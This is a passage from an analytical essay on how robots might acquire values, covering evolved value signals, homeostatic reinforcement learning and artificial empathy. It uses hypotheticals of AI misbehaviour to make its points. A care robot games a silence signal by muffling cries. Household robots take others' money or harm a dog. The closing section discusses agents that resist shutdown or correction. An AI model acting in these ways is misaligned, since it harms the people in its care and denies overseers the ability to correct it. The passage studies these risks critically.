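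Rohde and Di Paolo then used the estimate to train the agent. They froze the part of the network that produces $E$ and let only the three connections from the sensors to the wheels change. Selection now favoured agents with a high $E$, whatever their actual distance from the light. Light seeking quickly got worse, although the connections had changed only slightly, and after 50 generations the agent was avoiding the light. If $E$ had been a real judgment of success, light seeking should have improved or at least survived.

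The agent could get a high estimate by keeping the light on its left, without going near it. Having the light on its left had been a sign of being close only when the agent moved in its original way. Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift: the rule that produces the signal stays the same, but as the agent's behaviour changes, so does what the signal stands for. Each change in behaviour then makes the signal a worse guide for the next change.

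The same could happen to the care robot. Suppose the man's silence is a good sign that he is comfortable, given how the robot currently lifts him. If the robot trains itself to produce silence, it may learn to muffle his cries, or he may learn that complaining is useless. The robot would then have no way to tell that silence no longer meant comfort.

In other runs, Rohde and Di Paolo let the estimating neuron influence the rest of the network. Light seeking sometimes came to depend on this neuron, but only because it passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the agent turn left. Someone who found such a neuron in an animal, and saw its activity rise with success, might wrongly conclude that it judged how well the animal was doing.

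Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms, because a value signal that depends on the robot's behaviour will drift when the behaviour changes, and one that doesn't is the rigid, pre-specified module that Rutkowska complained about. The experiment supports the claim about drift well, but it is one small example, and the first round of evolution did not reward an estimate that would survive a change in behaviour. A sensor that measured distance would have kept working. They accept that engineers can fix a signal's meaning if the experiment is rigid enough, and an engineer may reply that a little rigidity is acceptable if the robot finds the light.

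That reply is less reassuring in moral cases. The experimenters could see the drift because they knew the true distance at every moment, and they could have put that distance back into the score. Nobody has a formula for how far a robot's conduct falls short of treating an old man decently. The simulation also contains nobody the agent could help or harm, and no conflict between goods. It can show that a simple signal may look like a judgment and still be useless for teaching the agent, but it offers no evidence about which signals would produce moral behaviour, let alone understanding.

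### Evolution as a source of value

Nobody chose the value signals found in nature. Animals that found sugar pleasant and burns painful left more offspring, so their descendants respond the same way. If evolution can also produce concern for others, the first signals behind that concern need no inner judge and no designer who knows good from bad.

In biology, altruism means behaviour that benefits another individual at a cost to the one performing it. Natural selection ought to eliminate it, and in 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a condition under which it would spread instead:

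$$rb - c > 0$$

Here $c$ is how much reproduction the altruist loses, $b$ is how much the recipients gain, and $r$ is how closely related they are. Suppose an animal gives up 1 unit so that others gain 4. If $r$ is 0.5, then 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, and the tendency to help spreads. If $r$ is 0.1, the result is −0.6, and it dies out. The helpers don't need to know any of this. Helping spreads because the relatives who benefit are likely to carry the same genes.

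Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tried this with simulated versions of a real robot a few centimetres tall. Eight robots had a minute to push eight food items to the white wall of a small arena. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the strengths of the 33 connections in its network. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept the points for an item or gave them away. If it kept them, it received $c$, and if it gave them away, the other seven shared $b$ equally.

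The researchers used cloning to vary relatedness, so that groups of eight robots ranged from unrelated to identical. They tested five levels of relatedness with each of five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations. Every population had 200 groups, or 1,600 robots, and evolved for 500 generations. The more points a robot collected, the more likely it was to pass on its genes.

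The robots began with random genes, none of them specifically for altruism, and shared about half of the food they delivered. Sharing then became common wherever $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and almost disappeared wherever $r$ was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed at about half and varied a lot between populations. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and genes often influenced one another, and biologists had doubted that it would hold under those conditions.

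The biologist Martin Nowak, a critic of Hamilton's rule, said that the study "tells us nothing" about whether the rule makes correct predictions for real organisms (MIT Technology Review, 2011). His objection matters to biologists, but less to the argument about homunculi, because selection based on food counts did produce costly helping in machines that had no idea of help.

The robots' altruism isn't much like morality, however. Even at the ratio most favorable to sharing, when the others gained a hundred times what the finder gave up, unrelated robots hardly ever shared. A care robot isn't related to the man it lifts, so this kind of selection would give it no concern for him. Something else would have to replace kinship. If manufacturers copied the best-selling robots, for example, they would be selecting robots that satisfy buyers, and the buyer may be a son who wants his father to be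 quiet.

The researchers also built the choice between keeping and sharing into every robot, so evolution only had to set it. The robots didn't learn during their lives, because their networks couldn't store memories of past encounters. They evolved a fixed habit, but a bottom-up learner needs an evolved signal that can teach it new habits. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* comes closer to this by letting the rewards evolve.

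Rutkowska's warning against "buck passing to evolution" applies here. Evolution can explain without circularity why an animal has a certain value signal. But we still need to know what the signal responds to and how, just as we do when a designer supplies it.

### What infants seem to start with

People who think human morality has a rich built-in start often cite *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Babies watched a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes, called the Climber, tried and failed to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a Helper pushed it up, and in others a Hinderer pushed it down. An experimenter then offered each baby both characters and noted which one it reached for. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the Helper. In further tests, babies preferred the Helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the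 Hinderer. Hamlin and colleagues took this as support for the view that judging others by their behavior is a biological adaptation.

If they were right, evolution would have given people a value signal that already concerns how individuals treat each other. A robot built only with signals for pressure and battery charge would lack something people have almost from the beginning.

But a simpler signal could explain the same choices. Scarf and colleagues (2012) noted that the Climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and argued that babies might just like bouncing and dislike collisions. This would be a rule like "light on the left is good", which matches something meaningful only because of how the show was staged. Hamlin (2015) replied that the Climber's eyes mattered. When the Climber looked steadily up the hill, so that babies could tell where it wanted to go, they preferred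 the Helper even without the bouncing.

Later attempts to repeat the original result were unsuccessful. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone got detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. They tested 32 babies between 14 and 16 months old, and exactly half reached for the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeats important infant studies with many more babies. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 37 laboratories and 567 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. About 49% of those who saw the usual show chose the Helper. Other babies saw the characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference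 is weaker than the original study suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

The result is strong evidence against the hill experiment, but weaker evidence against the ability it was meant to detect. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), a group of consortium members that includes Hamlin, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that they can't easily tell whether the phenomenon, the method or something else, such as the pandemic, was responsible. A larger sample also doesn't make a distractible baby's single grab more informative about what that baby thinks. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in July 2026, reports a positive result from a different method. The study used a show about a ball instead of a hill, and measured how long babies looked at each character instead of which one they grabbed.

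The claim that babies are born preferring helpers is, for now, too uncertain to support an argument about robots. Even if six-month-olds reliably preferred helpers, that wouldn't prove the preference was inborn, because other people have fed, carried and comforted them since birth. Humans might begin with fairly crude signals and learn the rest. If so, we still need an explanation of how crude signals could lead to concern about something like humiliation.

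### How a fixed signal can refer to a concept formed later

A robot's value system has to work from the first day, but the robot will form a concept of humiliation much later, if at all. That concept will be some pattern of activity in a network that has organised itself. The pointing problem is that engineers can't wire this pattern to the value system in advance, because they can't know where it will be, and it may differ from one robot to the next.

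In a 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner considers which human values genes can specify directly. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because taste receptors are in predictable places. But a child has to learn what death is, and the genes can't search the child's brain for the neurons that end up representing it. Turner infers that the genome can't directly specify the fear of death or a great many other human values, and that these must come from simpler rewards combined with learning.

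One reply is that learned concepts aren't always so hard to find in the brain. The part that specialises in faces ends up in roughly the same place in most people. Evolution could also use a crude stand-in for a concept. A newly hatched gosling has no inborn concept of "mother", but it follows the first large moving thing it sees, which in nature is usually its mother, and it later learns to recognise her in detail. Such stand-ins work only where the surroundings are reliable. A gosling that sees a person first may follow the person instead.

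Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, suggests a more general solution in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He divides the brain into a large part that learns almost from scratch and a smaller part, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, whose circuits are mostly inborn. The inborn part can't interpret the other part's thoughts. But it produces reactions such as flinching, and each reaction can train a predictor that learns which thoughts tend to come before it. Later, a thought alone can activate the predictor, which signals to the inborn circuit that a flinch is likely without conveying what the thought was about. In a more speculative part of the theory, Byrnes thinks that human social instincts depend on something like this, with brief moments in which we share what we take another person to be feeling.

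For the care robot, the inborn reaction could be a fixed penalty whenever the man cries out. The robot learns to predict cries from whatever concepts it has. If he often cries out when he is half-dressed and the door is open, that combination acquires a negative value of its own, and the robot starts closing the door. Nobody had to write "door" or "half-dressed" into the value system. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* describes human values similarly, as mental representations that encode the brain's estimates of reward.

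This answers Turner's puzzle about how value could attach to a learned concept at all, and it passes the homunculus test, since each part does less than the whole. But a concept can only acquire as much value as the fixed signal provides. Suppose that the penalty for a cry is again 20 points, and that this proud man cries out on only 2 of every 100 occasions when the robot exposes him. The learned value of exposing him is then

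$$\frac{2}{100} \times (-20) = -0.4$$

The robot still loses one point for each second of delay, so it won't stop for even half a second to close the door. It may have an excellent concept of exposure and predict his cries perfectly, but his shame has almost no effect on what it does, because shame rarely triggers the one signal that the designers built in.

Unlike evolution, engineers can inspect a machine after it has learned and modify it directly. *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes doing this in AI systems with a critic, a component that estimates how valuable the current situation or plan is. Once the system had learned a concept such as helping people get what they want, the designers would prompt it to think about that concept and raise the value the critic assigns to whatever representations were active.

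This removes the timing problem, but the designers would still need to know that the right representations, and no others, were active. A robot thinking about "helping" might also be thinking about the word itself, or about whoever gave the prompt. Even if the designers succeeded, a critic could still say that the understanding was the designers' and not the robot's.

### Goals that nobody programmed

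Rohde and Di Paolo also object that a fixed value system can't generate new values for situations that an animal's ancestors, or a robot's designers, never imagined. In *What if: Robots Create Novel Goals?*, Rolf and Crook hope that a value system could at least generate new goals, and that part of it could change with experience.

A robot's values can be kept separate from its goals. A value function estimates how much future reward the robot can expect from a given state of the world. Because it is a function, it also gives estimates for states the robot has never been in. The robot can therefore search for an imagined state with a high value and make it a goal. A household robot that has run out of chores might predict that a cake would delight its owner and start baking one without being told to. If the owner asks for something new, the robot uses the value function to evaluate the request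 before adopting it as a goal.

In Rolf and Crook's proposal, some of the rewards behind this function concern the robot itself, such as pain, curiosity and keeping itself running. The designers fix these. The robot's dealings with people shape the social rewards, which include empathy, obedience and acceptance. Rolf and Crook think this could capture subtleties that no list of rules would, because people would react badly to conduct they found unethical and the robot would learn to avoid it.

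They acknowledge that this could go wrong. A robot that has only lived in one house, where it may pick up anything its owner wants, might have no concept of property. If its owner sent it to the bank for cash and the cash machine didn't work, it could take someone else's money. Another robot might notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner and decide to silence the dog, perhaps by injuring it.

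Suppose the second robot has learned that a quiet evening is worth 5 points to its owner and that talking to the neighbours loses 1 point for time and awkwardness (the numbers are invented). It has never seen an injured animal, or anyone's reaction to one, so its estimate for the dog's injury is 0. Asking the neighbours to take the dog inside is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and hitting the dog is worth 5 + 0 = 5, so the robot might hit the dog without malfunctioning or being malicious. A person who had never seen an injured dog would probably still hesitate, because they know what being hit is like or can imagine it. The robot would need some other reason to give the unknown outcome a low value, such as a general caution about irreversible acts.

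Rolf and Crook present a diagram and a set of scenarios but haven't built the system. The homunculus objection applies most directly to their boxes for "empathy" and "social acceptance". Somebody still has to explain how the robot would tell whether a person accepts what it is doing or is just too polite, frightened or tired to object.

Even if it could, it might learn to behave badly from the wrong people. Rolf and Crook cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. A robot that values obedience and acceptance could fail in the same way. Rolf and Crook argue that if we want robots with human-like autonomy, we may have to accept human-like moral failures. The man in the bed might reasonably prefer a robot with less autonomy.

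## Bodily needs and concern for others

A robot might get its first values from having a body that can fail. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) points out that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. The care robot's goals, such as completed lifts, belong to its designers. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, to stay alive. It does this through homeostasis, keeping internal conditions such as temperature within the range it needs to function. The two neuroscientists regard feelings as the mental side of this regulation and want to build machines with something equivalent.

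A steel arm has little to regulate. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* therefore describes a proposal to use soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start repairing it. Its proponents expect such a robot to find its own ways of staying intact, and its basic goals and values to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

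This would give the care robot a reason to protect itself from the elderly man's fingernails, but not to protect him from its grip. Man and Damasio therefore add an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's, and expect ethical behaviour to follow. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue that the link has to involve feeling. Cognitive empathy is detecting another's internal state, whether or not one is moved by it, and a confidence trickster needs to be good at it. Affective empathy is having one's own internal state changed by another's. They say that research on artificial empathy has concentrated on cognitive empathy and neglected affective empathy, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour.

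### Reward as the relief of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns bodily needs into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed it as a theory of how animals learn, and it works as follows:

1. List the internal conditions that the body has to regulate, such as temperature and blood sugar, and measure them.
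2. Give each condition a set point, the value it should have.
3. Calculate the drive, $D$, a number that measures how far the body is from its set points.
4. After each action, measure the body again and recalculate the drive.
5. Reward the learner by the amount the drive has fallen:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale.

Suppose the care robot's battery has a set point of 80%, the drive is the distance from 80, and $\beta$ is 1. If the robot charges from 30% to 60%, its drive falls from 50 to 20 and it earns 30 points. If it adds the same amount of charge at 70%, it reaches 100%, its drive rises from 10 to 20, and it loses 10 points. So the value of charging depends on the robot's condition, as the value of food does for an animal.

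The learner also has to discount later rewards. A robot that charges at once and brings its drive from 50 to 0 earns 50. A robot that first lets its drive rise to 70 loses 20 and then earns 70 by charging, which also totals 50. Without discounting, the two courses are equally good, even though the second brings the robot closer to a breakdown. If a reward counts for 0.9 as much with each step of delay, the second robot gets only −20 + 0.9 × 70 = 43. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

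Such a learner can also deal with needs before they arise. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents that follow the reward rule learn to do the same, because warming up early keeps their temperature closer to normal later.

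The rule easily passes the homunculus test because it requires only a battery gauge and a subtraction, neither of which needs any idea of good or bad. The set point is also less arbitrary than the −1 for a cry, because a robot with an empty battery stops working whatever its designers think. But the rule refers only to the robot's own body.

### A monkey with food and a monkey without

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether simulated agents with bodily needs would help each other. Their simplest task imitates the primatologist Frans de Waal's experiments, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them had any.

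One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1, and Low energy stays Low until that agent gets food. The Possessor can EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the Partner's energy High. The Partner can't act. If either agent's energy stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the simulation starts again.

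Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. In two of them, they coupled the Possessor's drive to the Partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

| Condition | Does the Possessor sense the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count? | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | To eat, and hardly ever pass |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | To eat, and hardly ever pass |
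| Affective empathy | No | Yes, at half weight | To pass often, whether or not the Partner was hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, at half weight | To pass mainly when the Partner was hungry |

They trained 20 agents in each condition and measured how long both members of a pair survived, up to a maximum of 2,000 steps. Episodes became long only in the affective and full conditions. In the cognitive condition, the Possessor had all the information it needed to save the Partner, but its reward did not depend on using that information.

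The second task makes helping harder. The two agents are on a row of five positions, with the Partner at the left end and the food at the right. The Possessor has to walk to the food, pick it up, carry it back and hand it over, and it could eat the food instead at any point. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each portion. The drive is the square of the distance from the set point. The episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1, so eating too much can also end it.

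In the third task, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can collect, eat and share food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. At each step, each agent also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being immobilized by an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7. In one recorded sequence from the affective condition, a blue agent had run out of energy and stopped. A red agent fetched it a pellet of food, and the blue agent could move again.

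In both tasks, agents that regulated only themselves didn't learn to help, whether or not they could sense the other's condition.

Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable body as one that becomes less able to look after itself as its condition gets worse. By that definition, only the agents in the field task are vulnerable. In the other two tasks, a hungry Possessor can eat, walk and carry as well as a full one until the episode ends.

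### One step of food sharing, worked by hand

In the food-sharing task, Yoshida and Man define the drive as $-\ln P^*$, where $P^*$ represents how desirable a state is. They set $P^*$ to 0.95 for High energy and 0.05 for Low energy. The drive is therefore −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when energy is High and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 when it is Low, a difference of about 2.94.

Suppose the Possessor's energy is High, the Partner's is Low, and $\beta$ is 1. If the Possessor passes the food, the Partner's drive falls by 2.94, and the Possessor gains half of that:

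$$0.5 \times 2.94 \approx 1.47$$

But it hasn't eaten, so there is a 0.1 probability that its own energy drops to Low:

$$0.1 \times 2.94 \approx 0.29$$

Passing therefore gives the Possessor a reward of about 1.47 − 0.29 = 1.18, while eating changes nothing and gives 0. For a general weight $w$, passing is better than eating when $w \times 2.94$ is more than $0.1 \times 2.94$, which means when $w$ is above 0.1.

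This is consistent with Yoshida and Man's diagram of the possible transitions, in which eating always leaves the Possessor's energy High and passing always risks lowering it from High to Low. They conclude that a Possessor with no stake in the Partner does best by always eating.

The calculation looks only one step ahead, and an agent that plans further can afford to help at a much lower weight. A Possessor that goes hungry can eat at the next step, but a Partner that nobody feeds stays hungry. If the Possessor passes food whenever the Partner is hungry and otherwise eats, the Partner is hungry in about 1 step in 11, and the Possessor in about 1 in 110. If it never passes, the Partner is hungry practically all the time. Sharing therefore spares the Partner 10 hungry steps in every 11, and pays in the long run if

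$$w \times \frac{10}{11} > \frac{1}{110}$$

which means that $w$ only has to be above 0.01. So when help is this cheap, a little concern is enough, but with no concern at all the Possessor never has a reason to share.

The Possessor in the affective condition gave away so much food because it had to guess whether the Partner was hungry. With $w$ at 0.5, passing food is already worthwhile at the next step if the chance that the Partner is hungry is more than about 1 in 9, so the Possessor gave food even when the Partner probably wasn't hungry.

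### Reading a partner through one's own body

In these experiments the Possessor either received the Partner's exact hunger level as an input or had that number fed directly into its drive. Real animals have to infer another's hunger from its appearance. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that the other agent could see. A small neural network with fixed random connections, identical in both agents, computed the expression from the agent's energy.

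The Possessor uses its own energy and expression to train a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate energy from expression. Training reduces the average squared difference between the decoder's estimate and the true value. The Possessor then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the resulting estimate of the Partner's energy to calculate $D_{\text{partner}}$.

Yoshida and Man report how long both agents survived on average in the row of five positions, once the Possessor had trained its decoder:

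| Condition | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| Cognitive, with the Partner's expression as input | 356 ± 29 |
| Cognitive, with the decoded energy as input | 342 ± 36 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 |
| Full, with the expression as input | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Full, with the decoded energy as input | 2,812 ± 368 |

A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 1 ÷ 0.003 = 333 steps. So the Partner survived about as long in the cognitive condition as it would have with no help from the Possessor. The advantage of affective empathy is therefore clear, but the further advantage of full empathy is less certain because the ranges overlap.

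Yoshida and Man were surprised by how long pairs survived when the decoder was left untrained, so that its estimates came from random connections. Pairs in the affective condition still survived for 1,628 steps on average, and pairs in the full condition for between 1,100 and 1,200. They saw nothing similar in the food-sharing task and suspect the result has to do with energy being a continuous number. Perhaps even a random decoder's output changes somewhat as the Partner gets hungrier, which would make it a poor guide but better than none.

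The decoder works because the two agents express hunger in exactly the same way, but the care robot and the man don't share such signals. When its battery is low, the robot might move more slowly and show an orange light, and nothing in that experience would teach it that a man who has gone quiet and is gripping the sheet is in pain. The man can also hide what he feels, which the simulated agents can't do. Engineers could train a decoder on recordings of people instead, but then the robot would no longer understand him through its own body.

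### From artificial pain to empathy

*Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (Asada, 2019) proposes a similar route, starting from pain instead of hunger. Engineers would first give the robot a nervous system for pain. The robot would then develop something like mirror neurons, which are nerve cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Through these, the robot would come to feel others' pain. Asada expects this to grow from emotional contagion, in which one individual catches another's feeling, into empathy and compassion. A simple form of morality would follow, and the robot would eventually become both a moral agent and something that people owe moral treatment.

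Asada bases the design on the two pathways that carry pain in people. One registers the pain's location and strength, while the other makes it unpleasant and creates the urge to stop it. The robot would store images of situations in which it got hurt, along with whatever relieved the pain, such as pulling away or rubbing the spot. When it saw a person in a similar situation, its mirror system would activate the unpleasant part of pain. It would then recall what had helped and do that for the person. Asada cites a brain-scanning study by Tania Singer and colleagues that gives this some support. When people watched someone they loved in pain, the regions for unpleasantness became active but the regions for location and strength didn't.

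So far, Asada's group has built a touch sensor for the first stage. It consists of a soft silicone cylinder containing a disc of iron particles, on top of four flat coils. Pressure moves the disc, which changes the coils' electrical properties, and the sensor can tell the rub of a finger from the blow of a hammer by the shape of the signal. But a sharp peak in a signal isn't bad for the robot until something makes the robot avoid it, and at that point the designers have to supply a value, just as they did with the −1 for a cry. Asada calls the moral behaviour at the end of the route "a story of fantasy" for now. (Whether the robot would have to *feel* the pain is a further question, which comes up later.)

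Other researchers have built simplified versions of some of the later stages. The robot in *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* observes how a person moves a shoulder and maps the movement onto its own arm. If its joint would then enter a range that counts as painful, the robot generates synthetic pain and responds to the person. Like the self-decoder, this works only to the extent that the robot's body matches the person's. An old man's shoulder may hurt at angles that a healthy shoulder or a motor reaches easily.

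Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also follows the order of development. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (2022), Feng, Zeng and Lu start with an agent's experience of its own artificial pain, build mirror connections on that experience, and apply the model to a task in which one agent rescues another. The group's *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adds theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a small network likewise helps a partner by processing the partner's distress as its own.

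Even if the whole route worked, it would produce an urge to stop pain, which isn't the same as morality. A robot with only this urge might pull the needle away when a nurse came to give the man an injection. It would also have no reason to close the door when he was naked, because nakedness doesn't hurt.

### Who set the weight?

Yoshida and Man fixed $w$ at 0.5, so it did not change as the agents learned. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), calls the coupling term "hypothetical" and infers that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis before they will help.

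The coupling is a built-in disposition and passes the homunculus test. Before any learning, the Possessor has to sense its own energy, calculate two drives, multiply one of them by 0.5 and add the result to the other. It doesn't need to know that hunger is bad for the Partner or that helping is good. If $w$ were −0.5, the same parts would give the Possessor a reason to keep the Partner hungry.

The agents learned when to pass food and how to carry it across the row, and nobody programmed those behaviours. But they didn't learn that the Partner's hunger mattered, because it was part of their drive from the first step. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that concern for others emerged from bodily needs.

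The Possessor's needs mostly compete with its concern. If it had no needs of its own and its drive consisted only of the Partner's, it would have no reason to keep food for itself. Suppose that in the row of five positions the Possessor's energy is −0.6 and the Partner's is −0.8. A portion of food would lower the Possessor's own drive from 0.36 to 0.25, a gain of 0.11. It would lower the Partner's from 0.64 to 0.49, a gain of 0.15, but this counts for only half, or 0.075, in the Possessor's drive. So if the Possessor has one portion and looks no further ahead, it eats the food, although the Partner is closer to starving. The agent's own body does, however, give it practice in reading expressions.

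The weight could come from evolution or development instead of a designer. The condition for sharing, that $w$ times the Partner's gain must exceed the Possessor's loss, has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with $w$ in the place of relatedness, so such a weight might evolve among relatives. As for development, Asada describes a model by Yukie Nagai and colleagues in which a robot starts out with vision so poor that it can't tell its own movements from other people's. It forms connections that respond to both, and these survive after its sight improves. If something similar happened with pain, early confusion between self and others could leave a robot with a link to others that nobody had to install. But Nagai's model deals with movements, and it would take further work to show that the same can happen with distress.

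Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found the same division between knowing and caring in a different setting. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicts what its partner will do, and a separate number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's points count:

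$$\text{value of an action} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{own points} + \lambda\times\text{partner's points}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0, predicting the partner better didn't lead the agents to cooperate. When both agents had a high enough $\lambda$, they cooperated steadily. As in Yoshida and Man's work, the researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ themselves, and they say that it doesn't arise from the agent's needs.

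They also found that an uncaring partner exploits a caring agent. If the partner defects, an agent that cooperates anyway gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4. For an agent looking one round ahead, this is worth it whenever $4\lambda > 1-\lambda$, or $\lambda > 0.2$. An agent with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 will therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, and will earn nothing. A care robot with a fixed concern for everyone it meets could have the same weakness. It might leave the man to fetch a drink for a visitor who groaned convincingly.

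Another problem is what the weight should multiply. The simulated Partner has one need, with a known set point. A robot could perhaps estimate the man's hunger or temperature and compare them with normal values. But dignity has no known set point, so a robot coupled to his bodily needs could keep him warm and well fed while leaving him half-dressed in front of the neighbours.

### Whether shared vulnerability leads to care

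Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a stronger claim. They think that concern for others can grow out of the conditions of having a body, which would mean that nobody has to set $w$. Their argument, which borrows some of its terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with a body is part of the world, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the way it makes decisions. This makes it vulnerable.
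2. Some damage is final, and an agent that makes no effort drifts towards it. This makes it mortal.
3. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, the agent has to keep many possible futures open.
4. Other agents can open or close those futures, so it often pays to keep them safe and able to act.
5. An agent has no fixed boundary. If a partner coordinates with it reliably, the agent may come to treat the partner as part of what it has to maintain.

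The third step relies on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the future. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about within a given time. If a charged care robot can get to any of eight rooms in the next minute, its empowerment over that minute is $\log_2 8 = 3$. If its battery is dead, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids dying without being instructed to survive.

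Yoshida and Man's results seem to count against this argument. Their agents had needs, and those in the field could break down and depended on each other for rescue. Every episode also ended if either agent failed. Yet self-regulation alone produced no helping in any of the three tasks. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the work as support because care appeared once the agent's drive extended to its partner, but Yoshida and Man made that extension by hand. Their work shows what the fifth step might produce, but provides no evidence that an agent would take that step by itself.

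Yoshida and Man's experiment isn't a fair test of the whole argument, though, because the agents had little incentive to keep an episode from ending. Their reward depends only on changes in drive. When the Partner starves, a well-fed Possessor's drive doesn't change, so it receives no penalty when the episode ends. The agents were also trained with a discount factor of 0.99. In the row of five positions, an unfed Partner takes about 333 steps to starve, and a loss that far ahead would count for only about 3.5% of its size. Christov-Moore and colleagues reserve the word "mortal" for agents that can't start again after a reset, and they expect care only over long periods. Testing their argument would require agents that lose their whole future when they fail, plan far ahead, need each other, and have no coupling term.

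They also mention a simulation of an agent and its pet. The agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, so it tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. It gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. This comes closer to what they need, but it happened when the researchers included the pet's states among those the agent represented. An agent that counts the pet's movements as part of its own variety already benefits from them, so this choice seems to have much the same effect as setting $w$ above zero. Freedom of movement also isn't the same as welfare, since a pet that is free to roam may get hurt.

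The fourth step has a different weakness. It gives the agent a reason to look after only those partners that are useful to it, the same reason a farmer has to look after an ox. Albarracin and colleagues found that planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with a partner that returned favours, but slightly reduced it when the agent expected little in return. The man in the bed can't do much for his robot, and he will be able to do less each year. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit their claim about cooperation to situations where agents depend on each other enough, and home care may not be one of them.

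They also hope that such agents would be cautious about irreversible actions, because later learning can't restore the future options that an action closes off. Such caution would be useful for Rolf and Crook's robot, which was about to hit the neighbours' dog. But the blow would mainly close off the dog's options and hardly change the robot's own empowerment, so this caution wouldn't apply unless the robot already counted the dog's options.

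### Needs and the off switch

If a robot has a reason to keep itself going, it may also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Man and Damasio suggest that robots with feelings would not be dangerous, provided that the robots also have access to the feelings of others. Science News finds this a little optimistic.

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent may be more willing to accept correction because it shares our priorities. The first claim is only a comparison, so it could be true even if both kinds of agent were too dangerous to build. The second assumes that shared vulnerability leads to shared priorities, but people are all vulnerable and mortal and still fight over food.

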